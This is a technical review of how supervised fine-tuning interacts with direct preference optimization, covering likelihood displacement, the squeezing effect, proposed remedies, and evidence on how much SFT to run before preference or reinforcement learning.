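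DPO can make the chosen response less likely because its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 under the reference model. The only training pair prefers the first response to the second. A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss to zero, even though the chosen response has become less likely and only the third response, which was never in the data, has become more likely. SFT on the chosen response reaches zero loss only when that response has a probability of 1.

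Prior SFT affects both how much probability the chosen response loses and which other responses gain it.

### Why the chosen responses become less likely

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain the fall with an identity. For any prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\right]$$

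A response's DPO score is proportional to the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model, so every score starts at zero. Once training has changed the model, the average score of responses sampled from the reference model must be negative, because it is proportional to the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference model, so their average score should fall too.

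The identity holds for any training method, and a model can improve despite the fall it implies. At the optimum for the previous section's broad SFT model, the average log-ratio over that model's own responses is −0.33, yet the mean reward has almost doubled.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with and without prior SFT, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. With SFT first, the scores of both chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average score showed little trend, and the scores of chosen responses stayed above zero.

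This explanation is incomplete. If the pairs come from the SFT model's own samples, the identity only constrains the average over all samples, so better samples could become more likely while worse ones become less likely. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models that had no SFT, so SFT on the chosen responses can't be the only cause. The identity also doesn't show which responses gain the lost probability.

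### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the lost probability by looking at how DPO pushes down the rejected response. Take a single choice between several next tokens, with probabilities $p_i$ given by a softmax over logits $z_i$. A gradient step of size $s$ that lowers the log-probability of option $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i \;\;\text{for } i \ne y, \qquad \Delta z_y = -s\,(1-p_y)$$

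Every other option's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely option gets the largest boost. Because the probabilities must add up to one, options with only a small boost can end up less likely than before. The table shows the result of a step of size 2 with four options.

| Starting probabilities | Option pushed down | Changes in the logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
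| 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01 | Fourth | +1.20, +0.60, +0.18, −1.98 | 0.75, 0.21, 0.04, 0.00 |
| 0.30, 0.27, 0.23, 0.20 | Fourth | +0.60, +0.54, +0.46, −1.60 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.26, 0.03 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01 | First | −0.80, +0.60, +0.18, +0.02 | 0.29, 0.59, 0.12, 0.01 |

In the top row, the fourth option can lose at most 0.01, but the leading option gains 0.15. Nearly all of this gain comes from the second and third options, which the step doesn't target. In the middle row, where the distribution is flatter, all three of the other options gain. In the bottom row, the distribution is peaked again, but the step pushes down the leading option, and all the others gain.

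Ren and Sutherland call the pattern in the top row the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they prove that the option pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. Squeezing also tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the option pushed down is already unlikely, though this is not guaranteed.

Unlike a policy gradient, DPO pushes hard even on responses the model would almost never write. The push weakens only as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows relative to the reference model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) identifies the same weakness in vision-language models and reports that squeezing occurs when DPO doesn't reduce its gradient enough for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones.

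### What this means for a peaked SFT model

SFT can create both of the conditions that make squeezing worse. Ren and Sutherland tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. SFT on the chosen responses at first made the rejected ones more likely too, because the two are similar. As SFT continued, the rejected responses became less likely again, while the model grew more confident in the chosen ones. A long SFT stage can therefore leave a model with a sharply peaked distribution, in which DPO pushes down responses that are already improbable.

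They then ran DPO after 0, 1 and 10 epochs of SFT on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with the same learning rate in both stages. The more SFT the model had received, the faster the likelihoods of the tracked responses fell during DPO. This fits the theory, although likelihoods that SFT has raised also have further to fall. The result doesn't prove that the longer SFT produced a worse model.

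To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, even as the tracked responses became less likely. DPO can thus make a peaked model assign even more probability to the tokens it already ranked highest, whether or not the preference pairs favor them. This effect may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

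Preference pairs sampled from the SFT model should reduce squeezing, since the model itself wrote the rejected responses. The risk is higher with pairs from other models, whose rejected responses may be very different from anything the SFT model would write.

### When the two responses are too similar

The softmax example leaves out the gradient from the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, this gradient partly cancels the one from the rejected response, so the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and no other logit changes. If a model could adjust each logit independently, the chosen token would always gain probability in this case. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates once the responses have diverged, because the two contexts then differ.

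Yet Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one-token responses, where both responses follow the same context. They gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. That was harmless, because variants such as "yes" gained probability. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

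This happens because real models can't adjust logits independently. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the model's hidden state, and DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2.5, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−0.5, −1). Adding this to the hidden state changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2.25 and +1. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both, because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning and the subtraction cancels the part of their vectors that represents it.

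For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, a similarity measure based on the model's hidden states. They ran DPO on groups of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The likelihood of chosen responses rose in the groups with the lowest scores and fell further as scores increased. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a pair could be harmless for one SFT checkpoint and damaging for another.

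This kind of displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each prompt, and ran DPO with refusals preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Preference pairs sampled from the model itself are therefore not always safe to train on. If SFT has made a model's responses nearly identical, sampling from it will probably produce many pairs with this problem.

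### The gradient-field argument

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, offer a different explanation of why DPO is sensitive to SFT. Let $x_1$ be the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ the same ratio for the rejected response. The DPO loss on a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2) = -\log\frac{x_1^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

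DPO's loss depends on two ratios, which compare the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with their probabilities before DPO. Both ratios equal 1 at the start, so the loss is equally steep with respect to each. If training doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the slope for the chosen response becomes a quarter as large as the slope for the rejected one. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses faster than it teaches it to write good ones.

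They then set the reference probabilities to 1, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ become the probabilities themselves, and mapped the gradient for different starting points:

- If the chosen response is unlikely and the rejected one likely, training mainly raises the chosen response.
- If both are likely, the gradient is small and progress is slow.
- If the rejected response is very unlikely, training mainly lowers it further and does little for the chosen one.

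On this account, poor SFT leaves both responses unlikely, in a region where DPO doesn't concentrate on the chosen response.

The argument has serious limits, and Feng and colleagues report no experiments. In standard DPO, both ratios start at 1 whatever SFT did, so the map depends on having removed the reference model. With the reference model restored, the ratio of the slopes with respect to the probabilities is $\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_w)$, which does depend on SFT. But the slopes with respect to the log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so which response appears to learn faster depends on the choice of variable. A network also doesn't set two probabilities directly, and a model with only two variables has no third response to gain the probability that both lose. The starting point plausibly matters, but the squeezing experiments support that claim much better than this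 derivation does.

### Proposed remedies

Ren and Sutherland tried to prevent squeezing by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before ordinary DPO, so that DPO would no longer push down the probability of text that was already improbable. They used Qwen1.5-1.8B, 5,000 dialogue examples and two epochs of SFT. The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred this model to one that had SFT on only the chosen responses and the same amount of DPO.

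| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Adding the rejected responses to the SFT data made the model slightly worse after SFT, which makes sense because it had learned to imitate them, but better after DPO. The likelihood of other responses also fell more slowly, as the theory predicts. However, the result comes from one small model, and the judges disagree widely about the size of the benefit. Adding the rejected responses also doubles the number of SFT examples, so with the same number of epochs, some of the improvement could come from extra training. The method seems most reasonable when the rejected responses are acceptable but slightly worse than the preferred ones. If they are harmful or false, SFT would teach the model behavior that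 DPO then has to remove.

Another common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen responses to the DPO loss. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron both did this. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. This suggests that better pairs can matter more than a modified loss, at least when most of the original pairs contain two responses of the same type.

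Yin and colleagues vary the mixture of SFT and DPO during training. Their loss is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities. SFT dominates while the model assigns the preferred response a low probability, and DPO gains weight as that probability rises. On six coding tasks, they report results that match or exceed both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO.

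Some researchers change the optimization instead. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimizer that penalizes such curvature. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response. The problem may also extend beyond DPO. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) applies the same analysis to GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning algorithm that also lowers the probability of poor responses.

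### Does a falling likelihood harm quality?

A falling likelihood doesn't necessarily harm quality, because the effect depends on whether the responses that gain probability are better or worse than the ones that lose it. In the experiment on SFT with both kinds of response, the comparison model, which had ordinary SFT, showed the stronger squeezing but still improved after four epochs of DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the DPO-trained model to its SFT checkpoint 67% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 64% of the time.

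Shi and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and were already instruction-tuned. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models. Results were usually best when the chosen responses had a middling likelihood. A curve with a single peak fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line, though some of that improvement is automatic because the curve has an extra parameter. The best runs also didn't have the largest gap between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses.

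The best likelihood for the chosen responses also depends on the task. In the same experiments, models that assigned these responses a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those that assigned a lower one tended to produce more varied output. Adding an SFT loss had little effect on performance unless it changed this likelihood, and raising the likelihood too far could make results worse.

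Shi and colleagues suggest two better warning signs than the likelihood. One is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. With DPO, this entropy rose and then fell, and it often peaked when quality did. The other is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which means the model is more likely to pick unsuitable words.

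Results on code show that displacement is most likely to hurt when a response can't be improved much. A program that passes every test can't become more correct, so moving probability away from it has little benefit. Yin and colleagues built preference pairs from automatic measurements and trained six models of up to 7 billion parameters. For correctness, DPO after SFT lowered pass@5 by between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points in five models and left it unchanged in the sixth.

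Efficiency leaves more room to improve on the chosen program. In five of the six models, DPO after SFT raised the share of correct solutions that were more efficient than a baseline program. But DPO can also make correct solutions rarer. The chance of getting at least one correct and efficient program in five attempts rose in only four models, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two of the 500 test problems.

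## How much supervised fine-tuning should come before preference optimization?

A small amount of SFT before preference optimization usually helps a great deal, but the benefit of more soon shrinks. It is less clear when further SFT starts to do harm, though this seems to depend on the base model, the learning rate and how often the examples repeat. Most of the evidence for harm comes from models later trained on rewards for completing a task rather than on preferences.

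### Dividing a fixed budget

Developers who pay for training data have to choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each run between 100 and 20,000 examples, using 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of them for SFT and the rest for DPO. Each stage lasted two epochs. They trained separately for four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. GPT-4o judged the first two tasks, and automatic checks scored the others. Training after SFT always used preference data, even for math.

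With fewer than 1,000 training examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more examples, a larger share of preference data worked better, often about three comparisons per demonstration. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with 75% used for SFT.

The larger of those two datasets had more of both kinds of data, with 15,000 demonstrations against 1,250 and 5,000 comparisons against 3,750. Spending money on demonstrations instead of comparisons therefore can't fully explain why the larger dataset didn't produce a better final score. Either performance had already leveled off, or the additional SFT canceled out the benefit of the additional comparisons, but we can't tell which from the matching scores.

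Measuring a data budget in examples assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues spent $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison on GPT-4o for their math data. They also cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison for human work. When they varied the cost ratio from 10:1 to 1:5, most of the money was still better spent on comparisons after some initial SFT. The exceptions were small budgets and cases where demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

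These results are most useful to a developer with a limited budget and a single task, but they don't establish when to stop SFT if both kinds of data are plentiful. The experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, offline preference methods, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

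### Why the first demonstrations matter so much

Skipping SFT and applying DPO directly to the base models worked badly. The smaller models showed little or no improvement on any task. The larger models eventually improved at summarization and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples each, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations for SFT. They report that using less than 10% of the examples for SFT improved results on GSM8K, a math test, by 15 to 20% compared with using none. Instruction following improved more gradually. The pattern was similar with KTO, a method that learns from responses individually labeled as good or bad. Razin and colleagues had similarly found that SFT on 1% of the labeled inputs was nearly enough for reinforcement learning on NarrativeQA.

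Raghavendra and colleagues blame a mismatch in format. The math training data solved each problem step by step in a fixed layout, while the base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when instructed in the system message to show steps. They checked 50 test responses by hand for correct answers, multi-step reasoning, and the exact layout. DPO alone made the model show more steps, but it didn't teach the layout or meaningfully improve accuracy. When they moved a tenth of the budget to SFT, the model learned the layout and its accuracy improved meaningfully.

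They argue that the base model is a poor reference model because DPO penalizes the model for moving away from it, and the desired format is far from what the base model usually produces. If so, a smaller β should help, since it weakens the penalty. They tried this without SFT on 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and math scores rose slightly.

That improvement is small, which suggests that the penalty is only part of the problem. DPO's loss can also fall while the chosen and rejected responses both remain very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives a well-formatted solution a probability of $e^{-60}$. If DPO multiplies this by $e^{10}$ and divides the rejected response's probability by the same amount, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.693 to 0.127. But the solution's probability is then only $e^{-50}$, so the model will almost never write it. The SFT loss on the same solution would still be 50,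 so SFT would continue to raise its probability.

A smaller β would also help under this explanation. With β = 0.01, the same change lowers the DPO loss only to 0.598, which leaves more loss for further training to reduce. The β test therefore can't tell the two explanations apart, though both imply that a few demonstrations should help by making the desired format likely.

Chat training shows a similar problem. In *Zephyr*, Mistral 7B trained with DPO but no SFT scored 4.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4. With one epoch of SFT before the same DPO, it scored 7.00. In one example, the model without SFT answered a riddle about a race correctly, then kept printing the markers that separate turns in a conversation because it hadn't learned the format.

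DPO can make a base model worse on the quality it is meant to improve. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) covers more than 300 experiments with LoRA and a compressed variant of it. DPO on harmlessness comparisons raised the safety score of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B from 1.27 to 3.52 but lowered the base model's score from 1.26 to −3.70. The experiments didn't vary the amount of instruction tuning, so they can't show how much SFT the base model would have needed.

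Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give a better indication for general chat in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They stopped SFT at various points and ran DPO from each checkpoint. The win rate after DPO on AlpacaEval 2 rose quickly with more SFT and leveled off by about 150 steps. At their batch size of 128, that is about 19,000 examples, or a tenth of one pass through their SFT dataset.

### Do InstructGPT and Zephyr disagree about epochs?

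Results from two early chat models seem to conflict on whether to train beyond that minimum. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs. The models began overfitting after the first epoch, but the extra epochs still raised their reward-model scores and human ratings. Zephyr's developers tried one to three epochs each of SFT and DPO, and got the best result from one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. When SFT lasted longer than one epoch, extending DPO made the model worse.

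Epoch counts are misleading here because the datasets differed so much in size. InstructGPT was trained for 16 epochs on about 13,000 demonstrations, which is about 208,000 examples counting repeats. Zephyr was trained for one epoch on about 200,000 dialogues. The two models received almost the same number of examples, although Zephyr's were all different and often had several turns.

The measurements also came at different points, before reinforcement learning for InstructGPT's SFT models and after DPO for Zephyr. In the terms used earlier, the InstructGPT result concerns $Q_0$ and the Zephyr result concerns $Q_1$. The findings don't contradict each other, because longer SFT could raise $Q_0$ and lower $Q_1$ in the same model. The InstructGPT result doesn't show that 16 epochs gave PPO the best starting point.

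The preference stage may also matter. InstructGPT's PPO stage trained on the model's own responses, but Zephyr's DPO pairs came from other models. Such pairs carry a higher risk of the squeezing effect, which could explain Zephyr's decline after longer SFT, though its developers didn't test this. The decline was also small. Most MT-Bench scores in the comparison were between about 7.0 and 7.3, and they came from GPT-4's ratings of answers to 160 questions, so noise could account for some of the ranking.

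Both projects suggest that the usual signs of overfitting are a poor reason to stop. Zephyr reached 100% accuracy on its training preference pairs after one epoch of DPO, yet two more epochs improved its chat scores. InstructGPT's held-out loss began to rise during SFT, but training past that point produced an SFT model that people liked more.

The Zephyr developers also tested whether more SFT could replace preference optimization. After one epoch of SFT, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. A further epoch of SFT on the top-rated responses in the preference data lowered the score to 6.19, while one epoch of DPO on the same dataset instead raised it to 7.00. For that model, more SFT could not replace DPO, and the comparisons were useful mainly because they included worse responses.

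### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate also controls how far SFT moves the model. Wang and colleagues reduced the SFT learning rate from the common value of $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama 3 8B and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral 7B. They then ran DPO or SimPO with unchanged settings.

Their reason comes from a derivation that treats SFT as learning a hidden reward from demonstrations. They start with an objective that matches the model's behavior to the demonstrations and penalizes KL divergence from the base model. With one particular measure of the mismatch, this objective reduces to the ordinary SFT loss plus a term containing $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That term doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so its gradient is zero and it can't keep the model near the base model. A smaller learning rate crudely replaces the missing penalty, but the derivation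 doesn't determine how small the rate should be.

The smaller rate barely changed the SFT models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, raising Llama's by 0.5 points and Mistral's by 1.0. After preference optimization, the advantage grew to 5.0 points for Llama with SimPO (from 23.5% to 28.5%) and 5.9 points for Mistral with DPO (from 15.6% to 21.5%), but only 2.1 points for Llama with DPO. The table gives the uncorrected win rates alongside MT-Bench scores from GPT-4 Turbo.

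| Model and method after SFT | AlpacaEval 2, usual SFT rate | AlpacaEval 2, smaller SFT rate | MT-Bench, usual SFT rate | MT-Bench, smaller SFT rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 14.2% | 16.2% | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 21.3% | 25.0% | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.5% | 16.7% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 22.9% | 24.0% | 6.5 | 6.3 |

The benefit is fairly consistent for DPO but not for SimPO, where MT-Bench scores fell for both models. Mistral with SimPO also dropped from 22.6% to 14.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. SimPO did still bring gains on AlpacaEval. It has no reference model, so a better reference can't explain those gains, and the starting weights must have mattered.

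Wang and colleagues trained the smaller-rate models themselves, but for the usual learning rate they evaluated checkpoints released by SimPO's developers, so other differences in training could have contributed to the results. They also tried only one smaller rate for each model, so the results support checking a lower rate but don't identify the best one.

The same paper tests two modified SFT losses that keep a penalty for moving away from the base model. With one of them, Mistral's length-corrected win rate was slightly lower than with standard SFT before DPO (6.2% vs. 6.7%) but higher afterward (23.1% vs. 21.5%). Llama showed the same reversal, though its gain after DPO was only 0.7 points. Like the learning-rate results, these small differences suggest that staying closer to the base model during SFT can improve performance after DPO, even when it doesn't help right after SFT.

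### Do shrinking gains mean that SFT did harm?

Researchers have varied the length of SFT most systematically in experiments with verifiable rewards. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, so they controlled every stage. To test the effect of SFT length, they fine-tuned copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 math examples for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs, then trained each copy with PPO for eight epochs on separate problems.

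Scores on mathematics rose with more SFT and leveled off around eight epochs. Scores on other kinds of reasoning, such as code, logic and tables, peaked at two to four epochs and then declined. The improvement from PPO also shrank as SFT got longer. Qi and colleagues conclude that once a model has memorized the SFT data, reinforcement learning has little room to improve it.

A shrinking gain could mean that SFT has damaged the model's ability to learn, or simply that it has already taught what PPO would have taught. A simple formula helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose reinforcement learning can take a model at most to a score of $C$, and that it closes a fraction $f$ of the distance:

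$$Q_1 = Q_0 + f\,(C - Q_0)$$

Let $C = 50$ and $f = 0.5$. A model that scores 20 after SFT then finishes at 35, a gain of 15. If longer SFT raises the starting score to 30, the gain falls to 10 but the final score rises to 40, so the longer SFT was worthwhile. If longer SFT also makes the model harder to train, so that $f$ falls to 0.2, the final score is 34, below the original 35, and the developer would have done better to stop earlier. The gain shrinks in both cases, but the model with the higher starting score finishes lower only if longer SFT has also made it harder to train.

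By this test, the math results in *EvoLM* don't show harm, because scores leveled off but didn't fall. A second experiment also favors the more innocent explanation, that SFT left PPO little room to improve the model. Qi and colleagues varied the number of different SFT examples from 50,000 to 400,000. Math scores kept rising and the gain from PPO still shrank, which repetition can't have caused because each example was used only once. The limit must be how much PPO could teach this small model, not the maximum test score. After one epoch of SFT, the model solved only 12.8% of the math problems on a single attempt, and PPO raised this to 17.5%.

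Having less room to improve can't explain the decline on other kinds of reasoning, because it would only make scores level off. The decline suggests that long SFT on one subject can weaken other abilities, which should concern developers of chat models, whose users ask about almost anything.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) provides stronger evidence of harm. It studied models that navigate simulated screens, running reinforcement learning from checkpoints with one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model started with a lower reward but learned faster and settled at the highest reward. The formula can produce this reversal only if longer SFT reduced $f$ or $C$. The reward measured task success, so the result doesn't concern human preferences or a learned reward model. One epoch was the shortest SFT tested, so an earlier checkpoint might have done better.

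Results in mathematics offer some support for the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues found that repeating SFT examples kept raising scores after SFT but reduced the potential for later reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026) compares several SFT losses on two Qwen models, each followed by identical reinforcement learning. A loss called DFT produced better checkpoints than ordinary SFT but smaller later gains, especially in pass@16. The paper's own method also produced strong checkpoints, which kept improving and finished best overall. Since their high starting scores didn't prevent later gains, limited room for improvement probably doesn't fully explain DFT's small gains.

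Long SFT doesn't always cause this problem. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model learned component skills through SFT and then practiced combining them through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning started from four SFT checkpoints. Final results jumped once SFT had reached about 2,000 steps, even though scores before reinforcement learning had improved only moderately. Continuing to 4,000 steps neither helped nor hurt, although the SFT loss fell to about 0.0004, which means the model had nearly memorized its training data.

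The studies may disagree because of what their SFT data contains. Memorizing facts or skills from the data may do little damage when reinforcement learning needs exactly those facts or skills. But when the data shows only one way to solve a problem that has several, repetition may make the model produce the alternatives too rarely for reinforcement learning to find them. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

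These results also don't settle the question for preference optimization. The mathematics of reward variance applies to any reward, so RLHF could have the same problem if SFT makes responses too similar. But a reward model can give credit for a clearer explanation of a correct answer, which a correctness reward does not. RLHF may therefore still improve a model when, after SFT, training on a correctness reward no longer can.

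### What the base model can already do

The useful amount of SFT also depends on the starting model. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to improve general instruction following, with rewards from either a learned reward model or BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. This is closer to preference optimization than training on math problems is, because the prompts are open-ended and many involve writing.

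Llama 3.1 8B benefited from one initial epoch of SFT on 50,000 examples. For the Qwen2.5 models, SFT before reinforcement learning gave worse final results than reinforcement learning on the base model. Chang and colleagues give no figures for this result, so the size of the harm is unknown. The result still meets the test above because it concerns final quality, not just a smaller gain.

They attribute Llama's need for SFT to pretraining that probably included little or no instruction data. The scores fit this explanation. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 34.3 across four chat benchmarks, already above the 29.1 that Llama reached after its SFT epoch. Reinforcement learning with the reward model then raised Qwen to 45.9 and Llama to 31.6. A model that can already answer in a conversation gains less from learning the format, and SFT may replace its good response patterns with worse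 ones from the training data.

More SFT could still help Qwen when no reinforcement learning followed. One epoch on the 5,000 hardest prompts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 40.0, and 1,250 steps on the same prompts raised it to 45.8, almost the same as with the reward model. Llama had already had an epoch of SFT on the larger dataset, and going from one further epoch to 1,250 steps lowered its average from 33.2 to 32.1. A developer who plans to stop after SFT may therefore want to train longer than one who plans to continue with reinforcement learning.

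Current models can also need SFT for much more than learning a format. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a system that works through a computer's command line, was trained on more than 290 billion tokens of SFT before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The dataset behind Zephyr would come to about 0.2 billion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per dialogue. IQuest-Q1's SFT included tool calls and had two stages, with a lower learning rate in the second. Experiments that use 1,000 demonstrations to teach a model to lay out a math solution are a poor guide to how much SFT such a system needs.

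### Alternating or mixing the two kinds of training

The search for the right stopping point assumes that SFT has to end before preference optimization begins. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue against this single switch, because each stage improves its own loss and ignores the other's. They judge a model by a weighted sum of the two:

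$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and β = 1. A preference comparison ranks A above B, while an SFT example has B as its target. If $p$ is the probability of A, the DPO loss is $-\log p$ and the SFT loss is $-\log(1-p)$. With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Running DPO and then SFT instead moves $p$ toward 1 and then toward 0, where the DPO loss is very large. Training longer in each stage makes this worse.

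Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets, the gap between sequential training and the best compromise between the SFT and DPO losses never disappears, however long each stage lasts. Alternating between the losses closes the gap at a rate of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Their simpler method, ALRIGHT, trains on DPO with probability $\lambda$ at each step and on SFT otherwise. MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss has the larger weighted distance from its estimated minimum.

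The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary chat training because it covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. Developers do train in this reversed order when they fine-tune a finished chat model on new material. In the usual order, the model in the example would end up preferring A, as the labelers did. It would have forgotten the SFT example, but that may be what the developer wants. Forgetting is harmful when SFT taught something that the comparisons don't cover, such as a skill or a format.

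Fernando and colleagues still found a large benefit in their experiments with Llama 3 8B. They used instruction data written by GPT-4 for SFT and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues for DPO. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' responses with the chosen responses in the dialogue dataset.

| Training method | Win rate, 25% DPO | Win rate, 50% DPO | Win rate, 75% DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
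| One stage after the other | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Random alternation (ALRIGHT) | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Adaptive alternation (MAXRIGHT) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed much less. Alternation's scores ranged from 0.8 points below sequential training to 2.8 points above it. Mixing, which computes both losses at every step, gave similar win rates to alternation but increased the running time by up to 58%, so alternation's main advantage over mixing is its shorter running time.

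Some of the higher win rate may reflect style. In the published examples, the sequential model gave short, chatty replies like those in the dialogue dataset, while the other models gave long, organized answers like those in the GPT-4 data. A GPT-4 judge may favor the long, organized answers. The experiment shows that continued SFT preserves what the model learned from the SFT data, which helps when that data is better than the chosen responses in the preference pairs. It doesn't show the same benefit when the preference data is better.

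Mixing SFT into later training can also fail. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compares three ways of training on math problems with reinforcement learning. The model that had SFT first gained an early advantage, but it faded after the switch to reinforcement learning, which supports the case for keeping some SFT throughout. However, adding the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning objective with a fixed weight of 1 gave the worst result, well below reinforcement learning alone. Wang and colleagues also report unsuccessful attempts to combine SFT and DPO in a single objective.

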